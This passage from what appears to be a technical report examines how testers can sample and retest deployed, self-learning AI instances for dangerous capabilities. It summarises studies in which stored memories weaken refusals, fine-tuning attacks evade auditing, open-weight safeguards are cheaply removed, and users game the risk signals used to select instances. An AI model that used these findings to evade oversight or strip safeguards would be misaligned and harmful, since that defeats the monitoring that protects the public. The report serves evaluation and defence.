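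Pacchiardi and colleagues note that developers can let a system learn separately for each user or combine everyone's experience in a single model. A single model is easier to test because a change reaches all instances at once, so testers can look for it in one copy. But if they miss a change, it will be present in every instance.

When a test flags an instance, the testers should next examine other instances in the same tenant and any that read the same memory. If skills cluster, these instances are the most likely to be dangerous too. But the testers did not choose them at random, so adding them to the original sample as if they had would overstate how common dangerous instances are.

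### Stratified and risk-weighted samples

A random sample of a whole product includes few members of any small group. Suppose 10,000 of a million instances are agents that can run code and do security work. A random sample of 3,000 would include about 30 of them. Even if all 30 passed, the rule of three would put the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of dangerous instances in that group at about 10%.

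Stratified sampling avoids this problem. Testers divide the list into groups, called strata, and draw a separate random sample from each. They might test 1,500 of the 10,000 security agents and 1,500 of the 990,000 ordinary instances. They could also group instances by amount of stored memory, age, the tenant's industry or recent monitoring alarms.

The raw results would then exaggerate the danger, because security agents make up half the sample but only 1% of the product. Suppose 15 security agents prove dangerous and no ordinary instances do. That is 0.5% of the sample, but applying this rate to all one million instances would wrongly suggest that 5,000 are dangerous.

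Weights correct this. Each of the 10,000 security agents had a 15% chance of selection, so each one tested represents $1/0.15 \approx 6.7$ agents. Each ordinary instance tested represents 660. In general, if the test flags instance $i$ ($y_i = 1$) or does not ($y_i = 0$), and the instance had a probability $\pi_i$ of selection, the estimated number of dangerous instances is

$$\hat{N} = \sum_i \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}.$$

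In the example this gives $15/0.15 = 100$. If the test is perfect, the estimate is unbiased. A dangerous instance enters the sample with probability $\pi_i$ and then counts $1/\pi_i$ times, so it counts once on average. If the test's sensitivity is the same in every group, testers can correct for missed instances by dividing the total by that sensitivity.

The same method works when testers choose tenants at random and then test 30 users in each. In a tenant with 30 users, every user is tested, while in a tenant with 3,000, each user has a 1% chance of being tested. Users in the larger tenant therefore need 100 times the weight.

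Unbiased estimates can still be very uncertain. If one of the ordinary instances tested had also been dangerous, the estimate would have jumped from 100 to 760. Even 1,500 clean results are consistent with 0.2% of the ordinary instances, or about 2,000, being dangerous. The stratified sample reveals much more about security agents than a simple random sample would, but less about the other instances. Stratification also cannot correct for instances that had no chance of selection, such as those missing from the list.

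Testers who only want to find a dangerous instance can put most of their tests where the risk is highest. *Monitoring of chronic wasting disease (CWD) (IV)* gives an example for a fatal brain disease of deer. In the example, adult animals that die of causes other than hunting or slaughter make up 8% of the population and have five times the risk of infection. To have a 40% chance of detecting the disease when 1% of animals have it, officials need to test 50 animals if 10% of the samples come from this high-risk group, but only 17 if 80% do.

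Targeted sampling could help much more with AI instances if the dangerous ones were highly concentrated. Suppose that 8 of the 10 dangerous instances in a million were among the 10,000 security agents. Testing 3,000 of those agents would give a 94% chance of including at least one dangerous instance, compared with 3% for a random sample of 3,000 from the whole million.

That result depends on choosing the right group. If only one of the ten dangerous instances were among the security agents, the chance would fall to 30%, and if none were, it would be zero. Nobody yet has data on which users' instances become dangerous, so the first risk weights would be guesses. Keeping some tests for the rest of the list protects against a bad guess and lowers the chance only slightly if the guess is good. With 2,400 tests on security agents and 600 on ordinary instances, the chance in the favourable case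 would still be 89%. Over several rounds, the ordinary results would also show whether testers had overlooked another risky group.

### How unevenly agents learn

Sampling matters more if a few instances change much more than the rest. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) provides some evidence for this. It introduced EvoPathBench, a benchmark that follows agents as they learn from simulated trading tasks. The agents' memories and skill files change, while the weights of their base models, Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi-K3, stay the same.

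The benchmark has 1,800 learning paths, each with five tasks that an agent can learn from. The researchers froze a copy of each agent's memory or skills before the first task and after every later one, and tested the copies on tasks that the agents could not learn from. To measure forgetting, one third of the paths gave the agent two tasks of one kind and then three unrelated ones. The researchers compared its performance on the first kind before and after the unrelated tasks.

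They tried ten set-ups, including a baseline agent that learned nothing. In the table below, losses are in the study's scoring units, and a path with no decline counts as zero.

| | Baseline, no learning | SkillOpt | SkillBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths on which performance fell | 23.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| Average loss over all paths | 0.93 | 1.45 | 0.72 |
| Average loss on the paths that fell | 3.1 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
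| Average loss on the worst tenth of paths | 7.5 | 12.7 | 5.8 |

SkillOpt, a method that makes small edits to a file of written skills, caused losses slightly less often than the baseline, but its losses were much larger. The worst tenth of its paths accounted for about 87% of its total loss. Across the ten set-ups, this share ranged from 76% to 96%.

The share was also 81% for the baseline agent, so much of the concentration came from the trading tasks and random variation rather than from learning. The experiment measured lost skill, and dangerous gains may not be concentrated in the same way. It still shows that a small average change can hide large changes in a minority of instances. A sample of 10 instances would include none of the worst tenth about 35% of the time. Testers should therefore report the spread of scores as well as the average.

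The order of experience mattered too. In a smaller experiment, the researchers gave agents the same five tasks in three different orders. SkillOpt finished 5.6 points above the baseline with the original order and 3.9 below it with the order reversed. SkillBoost, which tries several revisions of its skill file and keeps the best, finished 0.2 points below the baseline with the original order and 5.9 above it with the order reversed. Two instances could therefore do the same work and end up performing very differently. This limits how far testers can predict risk from a user's occupation or list of tasks, which is a reason to sample at random within each group.

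*SEABench* (2026) compared agents that modify themselves with copies that do not, and found changes in both directions. In 3,435 attempts each, the self-modifying agents had 1,105 safety failures (32%) and the unchanged ones had 833 (24%). In 514 cases only the self-modifying agent failed, and in 242 only the unchanged one did. Learning therefore changed the result in 756 cases, although the totals differ by only 272. The study measured unsafe behaviour, not dangerous capability.

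Testers would have to examine the same instances more than once to see such changes in real use. Following a fixed group measures change more precisely than drawing a new sample each round, because permanent differences between users cancel out. But a fixed group never includes new users, and testers would miss instances outside it that have just become dangerous. A common compromise in surveys is to keep part of the sample for the next round and replace the rest.

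### Estimating rare behaviour from small samples

Researchers have found ways to study a single model's rare outputs without drawing millions of random samples. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) pause the model partway through its answers and use signals from inside the network to judge which unfinished answers are most likely to end in the rare event. They devote more of the remaining samples to continuing those answers, then apply weights to correct for the oversampling, much as in a stratified sample.

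Another approach splits a rare event into more common steps. If one answer in ten is mildly harmful, one in ten of those is worse, and so on, an event six steps along has a probability of one in a million. Testers can estimate each step from hundreds of samples instead of waiting for the whole event to happen by chance. RARETRAP, a method from *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), works this way and needs no access to the network's internals. It produced estimates for ten open-weight models and also worked on commercial models available only through an interface. Its estimates closely matched direct sampling where the researchers could compare the two, but the researchers don't claim that it is accurate for much rarer events. Each estimate also depends on the chosen mix of prompts.

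In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman and Gillman (2026) separate estimating how likely rare events are from exploring what they look like. Both could help testers who have a snapshot of an instance. If the instance writes a working exploit only once in 10,000 attempts, testers could use these methods to find that out with far fewer.

Testers can copy an unfinished answer and continue it a thousand times, but this does not help them choose instances, because they cannot do the same with the six months of use that made somebody's agent dangerous. If only 10 instances are dangerous and none of them is in the sample, no method of testing the sampled instances will find them.

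Testers can work in stages so that effort goes to the most promising instances. They could run a cheap test on 3,000 instances, a longer one on the 300 with the highest scores, and a full test with intensive elicitation on the top 30. This allows a larger sample for the same money, although an instance that fails the cheap test for an unrelated reason will drop out.

The other idea is to extrapolate from instances that come close to being dangerous. Suppose a test is scored out of 100, and an instance that scores above 90 is dangerous. None of the 3,000 instances tested scores that high, but 300 score above 50, 30 above 60 and 3 above 70, so the number falls tenfold for every ten points. If that pattern continues, about 100 instances in a million score above 80, and 10 score above 90. A count of passes and failures alone could show only that probably fewer than 1,000 in a million are dangerous.

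The extrapolation is reliable only if the pattern continues. It may continue if capability builds up through many small lessons, but it will not if instances become dangerous in one jump, because testers could then learn little about the rare cases from the near misses. Testers could check this assumption by predicting how many instances in a larger sample will score above 80 and then testing that sample.

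### Artificial accounts and donated data

Auditors of personalised recommendation systems face a similar choice. Every user of a social network sees a different feed, and outside auditors usually can't inspect the algorithm, so they can create artificial accounts, known as sock puppets, or recruit real users.

Morosini, Cen and colleagues ran 1,120 artificial accounts on X for 24 days in November 2024 (*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, 2026). They wrote 14 personas based on census and political survey data, with 80 accounts each. A language model played the persona and chose which posts to like and whom to follow. Accounts with the same persona could display a different age, gender or location, so the researchers could measure how the algorithm responded to that one detail while behaviour stayed the same.

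These details made little difference on average across all personas, but they did affect individual personas. The same change could increase a type of content for one persona and reduce it for another. An audit that reported only the average would have missed this, just as an average capability score can hide a few instances that have changed greatly.

Auditors have this control with artificial accounts because they know each account's full history. But the accounts cover only the kinds of user and behaviour that their designers anticipated, and their histories tend to be short. *Empire Amplifier*, a 2026 audit of YouTube, used each artificial account only once so that earlier activity would not affect later results. In reassessment, testers want to measure the effects of earlier activity, so they would have to keep each artificial account active for months.

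Audits that recruit real users give testers real histories to study. According to Morosini and colleagues, such audits are more realistic but cost more, and auditors can't study types of user who don't sign up or easily separate the algorithm's effect from a person's existing habits. For AI assistants, donated data can also be incomplete. In the two memory studies, ChatGPT users donated records of their conversations and the memories saved during them. Testers could read what ChatGPT had stored but could not restore a working agent with its tools, files and search index.

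Asking donors what their assistants have learned cannot replace testing the instances. Dash and colleagues found that ChatGPT had saved 96% of the memories in their data without an explicit request. The pages where users can view their memories may also be incomplete. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) created artificial users of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika and gave them unusual personal details, so that any later mention of a detail had to come from the account's memory. On average, the memory that users could see revealed about 20% fewer kinds of detail than the services had stored. All five services still revealed some details after the researchers had deleted the memories.

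Jarin and colleagues could measure this gap because they had planted the details themselves. Testers could use artificial accounts in the same way to find out what donated records leave out, and use donated records to make those accounts more realistic.

Neither volunteers nor artificial accounts are a random sample of a product's instances, so the 95% bound of 3 in $n$ does not apply to 3,000 of either, even if every one passes. The bound requires a random draw from the full list of instances, which usually only the developer has.

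## Instances deliberately trained toward a dangerous skill

A cultivated instance is one that a user has deliberately taught or equipped so that it gains a dangerous capability. Random sampling is very unlikely to find one. Suppose that one instance in a million is cultivated and that testers draw a new random sample of 3,000 each quarter. Each sample misses the instance with probability 0.997, so the chance of including it within a year is

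$$1 - 0.997^4 \approx 1.2\%,$$

even if the test is perfect. For an even chance, testers would have to examine about 159,000 instances a quarter, and for a 95% chance about 527,000.

The same samples are much better at detecting change through ordinary use, which tends to affect many instances at once, whereas an attacker needs only one. If a new memory feature had made one instance in a thousand dangerous, a sample of 3,000 would probably include at least one of them, by the rule of three.

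### What the user controls

Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish unintended drift from deliberate steering, although both can lead to the same dangerous state. In drift, the instance learns from whatever its user's work happens to supply, whereas in steering the user chooses the material, keeps what helps and discards the rest. Studies of learning agents usually report average effects, which can mislead here because a user who tries twenty sets of saved skills and keeps the best one gets the best result, not the average.

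A user who has deliberately trained an instance toward a dangerous skill has a reason to avoid testing, and may refuse consent or behave differently once they know how testers choose instances. Users whose assistants drift have no such reason, because they usually don't know that anything has changed. Developers will also have few confirmed cases of deliberate training, so they can't easily check whether their warning signs work.

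### How far a hostile user might get

Users might make an instance more capable or less likely to refuse. The evidence on capability is mixed. *CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that revised their own instructions and saved skills after failed attempts, while the model's weights stayed fixed. The tests used four openly available models and covered hacking competitions, simulated penetration tests and real software vulnerabilities.

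Going from four attempts to sixteen raised the share of tasks that unchanged agents solved by only 1.4 percentage points. With a similar budget of 16 attempts, self-revising agents solved 13.6 points more than unchanged ones. This gain ranged from 5 to 39 points across models and test sets, and was largest on a set of just 33 tasks. The self-revising agents adapted to one target at a time and could tell when they had succeeded, so the study doesn't show that a general hacking skill would build up over months.

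*When Skills Don't Help* (2026) provides contrary evidence from a reanalysis of 180 runs of a hacking agent, which received one of four amounts of written guidance in each run. Such guidance reportedly raises success rates by an average of 16.2 points in other fields, but it made little difference here. The paper attributes this to the agent's tools, which already returned precise feedback that served the same purpose as the guidance. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) puts the spread between the conditions at 8.9 points, well within what chance would produce. If the runs were evenly divided, though, each condition had only 45, and 8.9 points is a difference of four runs. An experiment of that size could easily miss a real gain of 15 points.

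Averages also hide large gains on particular tasks. In *SkillsBench* (2026), written skills raised success by an average of 67 percentage points on the ten tasks that benefited most. Success on one of them, detecting network intrusions, rose from 0% to 81.5%. These were ordinary tasks, and the ten best results from a much larger set, but a user who deliberately trains an instance would also select for the largest gains.

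The evidence on refusals is more consistent. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models memories of harmless past tasks without changing their weights. On one set of harmful web requests, GPT-4o's compliance rose from 37% to 50% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 17% to 23%. With other text of the same length in place of the memories, the rates were 38% and 17%, so the content of the memories caused the increase. Records of harmful tasks that the agent had carried out raised compliance further.

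Two other studies found the same pattern. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that a coding agent's refusal rate fell by 45% after it built up memory, while the success rate of harmful instructions rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026), agents that refined their skills on only harmless tasks carried out more harmful requests. Nobody in these experiments searched for the memory that would weaken refusals most, so a hostile user could probably weaken them further.

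Some companies also let customers fine-tune hosted models, which changes the weights. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, studied eight published attacks on such services. Basic moderation of the training data didn't detect them. Many of the resulting models looked fairly safe on a standard test and gave harmful answers only under conditions the attacker knew. A test of a snapshot could therefore miss the danger even if testers had chosen the right instance.

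### Choosing instances by risk signals

Testers can improve their odds of including the cultivated instance by looking for warning signs, such as unusual tools or a large store of security notes. Suppose these signs flag 10,000 of the million instances, and this group has an 80% chance of containing the cultivated one. If testers examine a random 3,000 of the 10,000, their chance of including it is $0.8 \times 0.3 = 24\%$, compared with 0.3% for a random 3,000 from the whole product.

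In general, suppose that the signals flag $G$ of $N$ instances and that the flagged group contains the cultivated instance with probability $f$. Testing $n$ of the group then finds it with probability

$$f \cdot \frac{n}{G}, \qquad \text{compared with} \qquad \frac{n}{N}$$

for a random sample. The signals help only if $f$ is greater than $G/N$, which is 1% in this example. Once users learn the signals, $f$ may fall a long way. The figures below are illustrative and assume a perfect test and a new random draw from the same group each quarter.

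| Chance that the flagged group contains the instance | Chance of finding it in one round | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 24% | 61% |
| 20% | 6% | 15% |
| 1% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 0.03% | 0.08% |

In the last row, using the signals is worse than choosing instances at random, because they direct tests away from the cultivated instance. Reserving some tests for unflagged instances barely helps. If that instance were outside the flagged group, 600 random tests among the other 990,000 instances would have a 0.06% chance of including it.

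*Passenger Profiling and Screening for Aviation Security* models the same problem in airport security, where attackers change their behaviour to look harmless. Profiling that was set up optimally still did at least as well as no profiling, and the benefit was larger when the profile was harder to game. But finding the optimal set-up requires an estimate of how much attackers can game the profile. A developer that kept assuming 80% after the real figure had fallen to 0.1% would do worse than by sampling at random.

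Egler and colleagues' auditing agent gives some idea of how good a signal might be. It examined the training data, compared the model before and after fine-tuning, and detected 56.2% of the hostile fine-tunes while wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless ones. At those rates, it would flag about 10,000 of a million instances, with a 56.2% chance that the deliberately trained instance was among them. Testing 3,000 of the flagged instances would then find it about 17% of the time.

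Even that estimate is unreliable. The researchers ran 100 audits of five harmless fine-tunes, so the 1% rate amounts to one false alarm. When they allowed no false alarms, the same set-up detected only 6.2% of the attacks. They also took the attacks from published research, whereas a real attacker might invent a new one in response to the detector.

Concentrating on the riskiest instances can waste tests too. Press, in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, considers screening in which the same person may be checked repeatedly. If person $i$ is the wanted one with probability $p_i$, and each check selects that person with probability $q_i$, the mean number of checks needed is

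$$\sum_i \frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

Selecting all $N$ people equally often ($q_i = 1/N$) takes $N$ tests on average. Selecting them in proportion to their risk ($q_i = p_i$) also takes $N$, because repeated checks on the same innocent people cancel out the benefit of targeting. The average is lowest when $q_i$ is proportional to $\sqrt{p_i}$. In the example with 10,000 flagged instances, this reduces the average from a million tests to about 286,000, and only 17% of the tests go to the flagged group.

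However, a developer with 12,000 tests a year shouldn't follow the square-root rule. The mean depends heavily on the 20% of cases in which the instance is outside the flagged group, and these would take far longer than a year to resolve. Within a year, the rule would find the instance about 15% of the time, while putting all the tests into the flagged group would find it 61% of the time. If the developer also recorded which instances it had tested, to avoid repeats, it could cover all 10,000 flagged instances during the fourth quarter and raise the chance to 80%, provided the user had finished training the instance before it was tested.

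### Having testers cultivate instances

Testers can cultivate an instance themselves, instead of looking for one, and measure how dangerous it becomes. OpenAI researchers did something similar by training the weights of gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, before the company released it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks. They assumed an adversary with technical expertise and a computing budget of millions of dollars.

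The training reduced refusals to nearly zero. Biology scores rose substantially, mostly because the model stopped refusing and could browse the web. Cyberattack scores improved only slightly, within the margin of error, after training on 264 hacking challenges. The model remained less capable overall than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk threshold. These results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

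Such an experiment proves that a determined user could reach at least the level that the testers reached. It can't show that nobody could go further. Let $H$ be all the sequences of learning material a user could choose, $A$ the ones that testers tried, and $C(h)$ the capability that results from sequence $h$. Since $A$ is only part of $H$,

$$\max_{h \in A} C(h) \;\le\; \max_{h \in H} C(h).$$

Testers can measure the left side but not the right. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have reached the maximum, because their training data was limited and their scaffolds were simple. They tried other methods for the cyberattack tests, including an extra selection step in the scaffold, but none added more than four points. Fan and colleagues later gained much more by letting agents revise their scaffolds, though with different models and tests.

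Past jumps have been larger still. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws. With a better scaffold, the same model exploited 71% on its first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts.

Testers may also stop too soon. In one experiment in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, an agent's safety held steady until it suddenly collapsed at round 60, so a test that ended at round 50 would have missed it. Hostile users can also outnumber testers, so a small team can't assume that it has found the worst case. For a hypothetical example, if 200 users independently tried different approaches, and each had a 1% chance of beating the testers' best result, the chance that at least one would succeed is 87%.

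### When base-model tests are enough

A developer could reply that its tests of the base model already set an upper bound on capability, even for instances deliberately trained toward a dangerous skill. The EU's rules support this approach. The European Commission's chapter requires testers to be at least as good at elicitation as the relevant attackers, and lists fine-tuning among the techniques for this. It also calls for giving testers adequate access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards.

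The reply is convincing for refusals. If testers have examined a version that never refuses, a user who wears down an instance's refusals can't bring out a capability that refusals hid from the testers. The memory experiments by Zhao and colleagues would then be no reason to doubt the original capability result.

For capability, the reply holds if users can't change the weights, and if testers gave the model tools, learning material and practice at least as good as what a hostile user could provide. Barnett and Thiergart similarly argue that misuse tests work only when evaluators are better than attackers at finding dangerous capabilities. Testers can plausibly outdo an amateur, but perhaps not a government. The chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, whereas a user can spend a year on one target. Testers can make up some of the difference by running many copies in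 parallel.

The added danger also depends on what the user already knows. Someone who can teach an instance how to make a weapon may not need its help, so the instance may add little to the danger that person already poses. Barnett and Thiergart make a similar point about sophisticated attackers, but add that it fails if AI gives them new abilities or allows attacks on a much larger scale. An expert could also share a trained instance's skills with people who couldn't have taught it themselves.

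The reply helps less when the base model has already failed the test. OpenAI, for example, treated its ChatGPT Agent as having High capability in biology and chemistry. Safety then depends on refusals and other safeguards, so a cultivated instance is dangerous if it gets around them, even if it has learned nothing new about biology. Testers would need to check the safeguards on adapted instances, because testing a version without safeguards doesn't measure how well they work.

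### Limiting what instances can learn or do

Developers can also limit every instance, so that they rely less on finding the dangerous one. In the example at the start of this section, a limit that defeated one attempt in fifty would stop more cultivated instances than a year of random sampling would find.

Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest two limits on learning. "Gated adaptation" stops a system from accumulating experience beyond the point where its behaviour can be reliably predicted, and "circuit-breakers" pause or reverse learning when a monitor detects a problem. Either could also interrupt legitimate work. Storing examples of refusals had a similar drawback in experiments by Zhao and colleagues. It kept compliance with harmful requests down but made agents refuse harmless requests more often.

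Removing dangerous knowledge from the base model would affect fewer ordinary users, but it's hard to do reliably. OpenAI roughly halved the material from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's original training, but Wallace and colleagues found that this had no substantial effect on its biology performance relative to a comparable model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that lower test scores don't show that a capability has been completely or robustly removed.

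Another option is for developers to keep highly dual-use capabilities out of widely available models but give accredited researchers access to them. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of biology tasks for AI agents, discusses such proposals. It suggests offering tiered access to help with designing DNA fragments or operating laboratory robots, but blocking everyone from getting help with evading DNA screening.

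Such limits would also make risk signals harder to game. If only 10,000 vetted accounts could run the tools that a dangerous skill requires, a cultivated instance would have to be among them. Then $f$ would be 100%, and testing 3,000 of them would find the instance 30% of the time. The user couldn't leave the group without losing the tools. This works only if the developer enforces the limit and the skill really needs those tools.

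### Instances run from downloaded weights

Instances that people run from downloaded weights never appear on the developer's sampling list. The developer also has no logs to search for risk signals and cannot limit what these instances learn. Barnett and Thiergart point out that attackers have almost the same access as testers. This removes much of the advantage that strong base-model tests rely on.

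Removing safeguards from such models is cheap. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites researchers who undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of computing. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute confirmed that a few dozen training examples could remove safeguards within minutes, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026). That paper stresses that fine-tuning services for hosted models have the same weakness. However, a company can withdraw a hosted model or close an account, but can't recall weights that people have already copied. Hidden watermarks in the weights could help investigators trace a modified copy, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that further fine-tuning can weaken or remove the watermarks.

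The developer therefore has to estimate the worst case before release. OpenAI says in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that testing should cover a reasonable range of ways malicious people could feasibly modify a model, and its fine-tuning experiment tried to do this. But methods and scaffolds keep improving, and people can apply them to old weights. A developer could repeat the experiment every year to learn how dangerous its released model has become, but it could do little about a bad result except warn people and hold back the next model.

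OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with models already available, reasoning that a release adds little danger if attackers can get something as good elsewhere. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this reasoning could allow a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, to eventually reach a dangerous level. Also comparing each release with a fixed level of danger would prevent this.

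Downloadable models also limit what retesting hosted products can achieve. *BioTIER* (2026) cites a May 2026 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models were four months behind the best closed ones. The gap may differ for hazardous skills, but if it is similar, a user whom a provider blocks today could train a comparable instance at home within months. That makes safeguards outside the AI system, such as screening DNA orders, more important, because they work the same way wherever the instance runs.

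## Finding out whether memory, scaffold or base model caused a gain

When a test flags an instance, the developer has to decide what to change and for whom. A gain from memory may affect only one instance, and deleting the notes may end it. A gain from a new scaffold can reach everyone whose agents use it, while a gain from a new base model affects all users, including those whose instances nobody has tested. Withdrawing a base model because of one user's notes would needlessly take it away from everyone else.

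Comparing this month's score with last year's can't show whether memory, scaffold or base model caused a gain, because all three may have changed in between, along with the testers' skill at elicitation. Testers can rule out the effect of their own skill by testing old and new components side by side, with the same prompts and time limits.

### Testing every combination

If the base model, memory and scaffold can each be old or new, there are eight combinations, and testing all of them is called a full factorial design. B, M and S stand for the new base model, memory and scaffold. "None" is the system at its last full test, which testers restore from the snapshot they saved then. The invented scores below could be percentages of attack tasks solved.

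| New components | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| B | 26 |
| M | 30 |
| S | 24 |
| B and M | 44 |
| B and S | 32 |
| M and S | 42 |
| B, M and S | 62 |

The score has risen by 42 points, but two obvious ways of dividing that gain disagree. Adding each new component by itself to the old system raises the score by 6 points for the base model (B), 10 for memory (M) and 4 for the scaffold (S), a total of 20. Putting each old component by itself back into the new system lowers the score by 20 for B, 30 for M and 18 for S, a total of 68. The totals differ because the components improve one another's effects. For example, a better model makes more use of the same notes. Adding components singly misses these combined effects, while removing them singly counts the effects more than once.

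Some combinations may not run, such as when the old scaffold can't read the new memory format. The number of combinations doubles with each extra component. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) had four components and used a common shortcut, testing only 8 of the 16 combinations. These were chosen so that interactions between pairs of components did not distort the estimated effect of each component.

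That shortcut doesn't work with three components. Using all eight scores, the average with B is 12 points higher than the average without it, and the same calculation gives 19 for M and 10 for S. If testers ran only the four combinations with an even number of new components (none, BM, BS and MS), they would get 7 for B, 17 for M and 5 for S.

A developer often needs less than the full design. To learn whether restoring the old memory would make this instance safe, it needs only the scores with and without the new memory. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) says a series of single comparisons is usually enough to find the first unsupported causal claim. It also warns that the result of removing a component holds only for the configuration tested.

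### Dividing the gain with Shapley values

The Shapley value is a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint gain. Imagine installing the three new components one after another. What each adds depends on what is already there, so the rule takes the average over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \bigl[v(P \cup \{i\}) - v(P)\bigr].$$

Here $v$ is the score, $n$ is the number of components and $P$ is the set installed before component $i$. Three components can be installed in six orders.

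| Order | B adds | M adds | S adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, M, S | 6 | 18 | 18 |
| B, S, M | 6 | 30 | 6 |
| M, B, S | 14 | 10 | 18 |
| M, S, B | 20 | 10 | 12 |
| S, B, M | 8 | 30 | 4 |
| S, M, B | 20 | 18 | 4 |
| Average | 12.3 | 19.3 | 10.3 |

Every row adds up to 42, so the averages do too, apart from rounding.

The rule splits combined effects equally. B and M together add 24 points to the old system, which is 8 more than the sum of their separate effects. M and S also have an extra 8, and B and S an extra 2. A further 4 points appear only when all three are present. Each component gets its own effect, half of the extra from each pair it belongs to, and a third of the last 4 points. For the base model,

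$$\phi_B = 6 + \frac{8+2}{2} + \frac{4}{3} \approx 12.3.$$

This equal split is a convention, since the scores don't show that the notes and the model that reads them each account for half of the extra 8 points. *MemTrial* (2026), which measures how individual memories affect an investment agent's decisions, uses a different convention, the Banzhaf value. The Banzhaf value gives equal weight to every combination of the other components. In the example, it produces the 12, 19 and 10 found above, which add up to 41 rather than 42.

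Neither convention gives the effect of deleting the new memory. Its Shapley value is 19.3, but removing it from the current system lowers the score by 30, from 62 to 32. A developer choosing a remedy should therefore look at the original scores. Suppose 40 is the dangerous level. Restoring the old memory brings the score down to 32, but restoring the old base model leaves it at 42, and restoring the old scaffold leaves it at 44. The score of 32 is also the best estimate for users who have the new model and scaffold but lack these notes, and it is 12 points above the old system's score.

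### Controls for memory

Removing notes also shortens the model's input. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that performance could fall as inputs grew, even when the researchers filled the extra space with blanks. A control with an empty memory may therefore have an advantage. Testers can add another control that replaces the notes with irrelevant text of the same length.

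*Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) tested both erasing and replacing agents' saved files. The researchers copied agents partway through their tasks, just after the software had replaced the agents' context and left them dependent on those files. Erasing the files lowered the success rate by an average of 14.1 percentage points. Replacing them with files of similar length from another task lowered it by 11.5 points, so most of the benefit came from the files' content. The researchers had trained these agents to use saved files, so other agents may depend on them less.

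The choice of filler can change a control memory's score. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Yinuo Liu (2026) asked five small models to find a four-digit code in a longer text. With neutral filler, four of them were at least 97% accurate in texts of up to 4,000 tokens. Liu also tested one of the four on longer texts. There, statements in the same format as the answer, some giving a rival code for the same word, cut its accuracy to between 11% and 21%. If testers borrow a control memory from another user who works on similar servers, it might contain rival passwords. The control would then score too low, and the real notes would look more useful than they are.

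Blanks are a poor filler too, because they cut one model's score on a general-knowledge test from 59% to 36%, while the same length of neutral text lowered it by less than two points. Liu also questions the 2025 study's other method, which hid the filler from the model's attention. In the code-finding task, hiding the filler lowered the score by 46 points at 32,000 tokens, while leaving it visible did not reduce the score. Ordinary prose on an unrelated subject therefore seems the safest filler, although the models tested were small and may not represent deployed assistants.

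Even harmless text may occasionally have an effect. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) gave six models a memory about houseplants and measured which news outlets they cited. On average, none of the five measures changed detectably. One model, Fable, included right-leaning outlets 20 percentage points more often, but chance alone could produce one or two such results among the thirty combinations of model and measure.

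Testers also have to repeat their runs. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 11 of 15 customer-service tasks, then 13 of 15 when the researchers reran the identical set-up. In the invented example, suppose each score came from 100 independent attempts. The 30-point effect of memory would have a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 7 points, so it would be clear. The extra 8 points from combining B and M would have a standard error of 9 points, and the last 4 points would have a standard error of 13, so either could be due to chance. Reducing the 13-point error to 2 points would take about 4,200 attempts for each combination. Using the same tasks throughout would reduce the errors and the number of attempts needed.

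Testers can also mistake the effect of extra computing power for that of a better memory or scaffold. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a test of coding agents, the model Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with one scaffold and 2.6 million with another, but solved about the same share of tasks. Testers should give every combination the same limits on tokens, time and attempts, but they shouldn't force each to use the same amount, because one benefit of memory is that it saves work. In *VibeMemBench* (2026), a benchmark of 111 coding tasks, all five models took fewer steps when they received a relevant note, including one whose success rate did not change.

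An extra run that gives a copy without the notes five times the computing power would show how much of memory's benefit comes from saving work. If the copy succeeds, the notes reduce the computing power an attack needs. If it still fails, they may make the attack possible.

### Moving memory to another model

Testers can give the same notes to another base model. If that model improves too, copying the notes can transfer the gain, so deleting the original file won't eliminate it if the user has already made a copy.

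Experiments with such transplants have had conflicting results. For each task, *VibeMemBench* selected a note that had helped one model and gave it to five others. Success rates rose by 1.1 to 4.5 points for four of them and stayed the same for the fifth, but chance could explain all of these increases.

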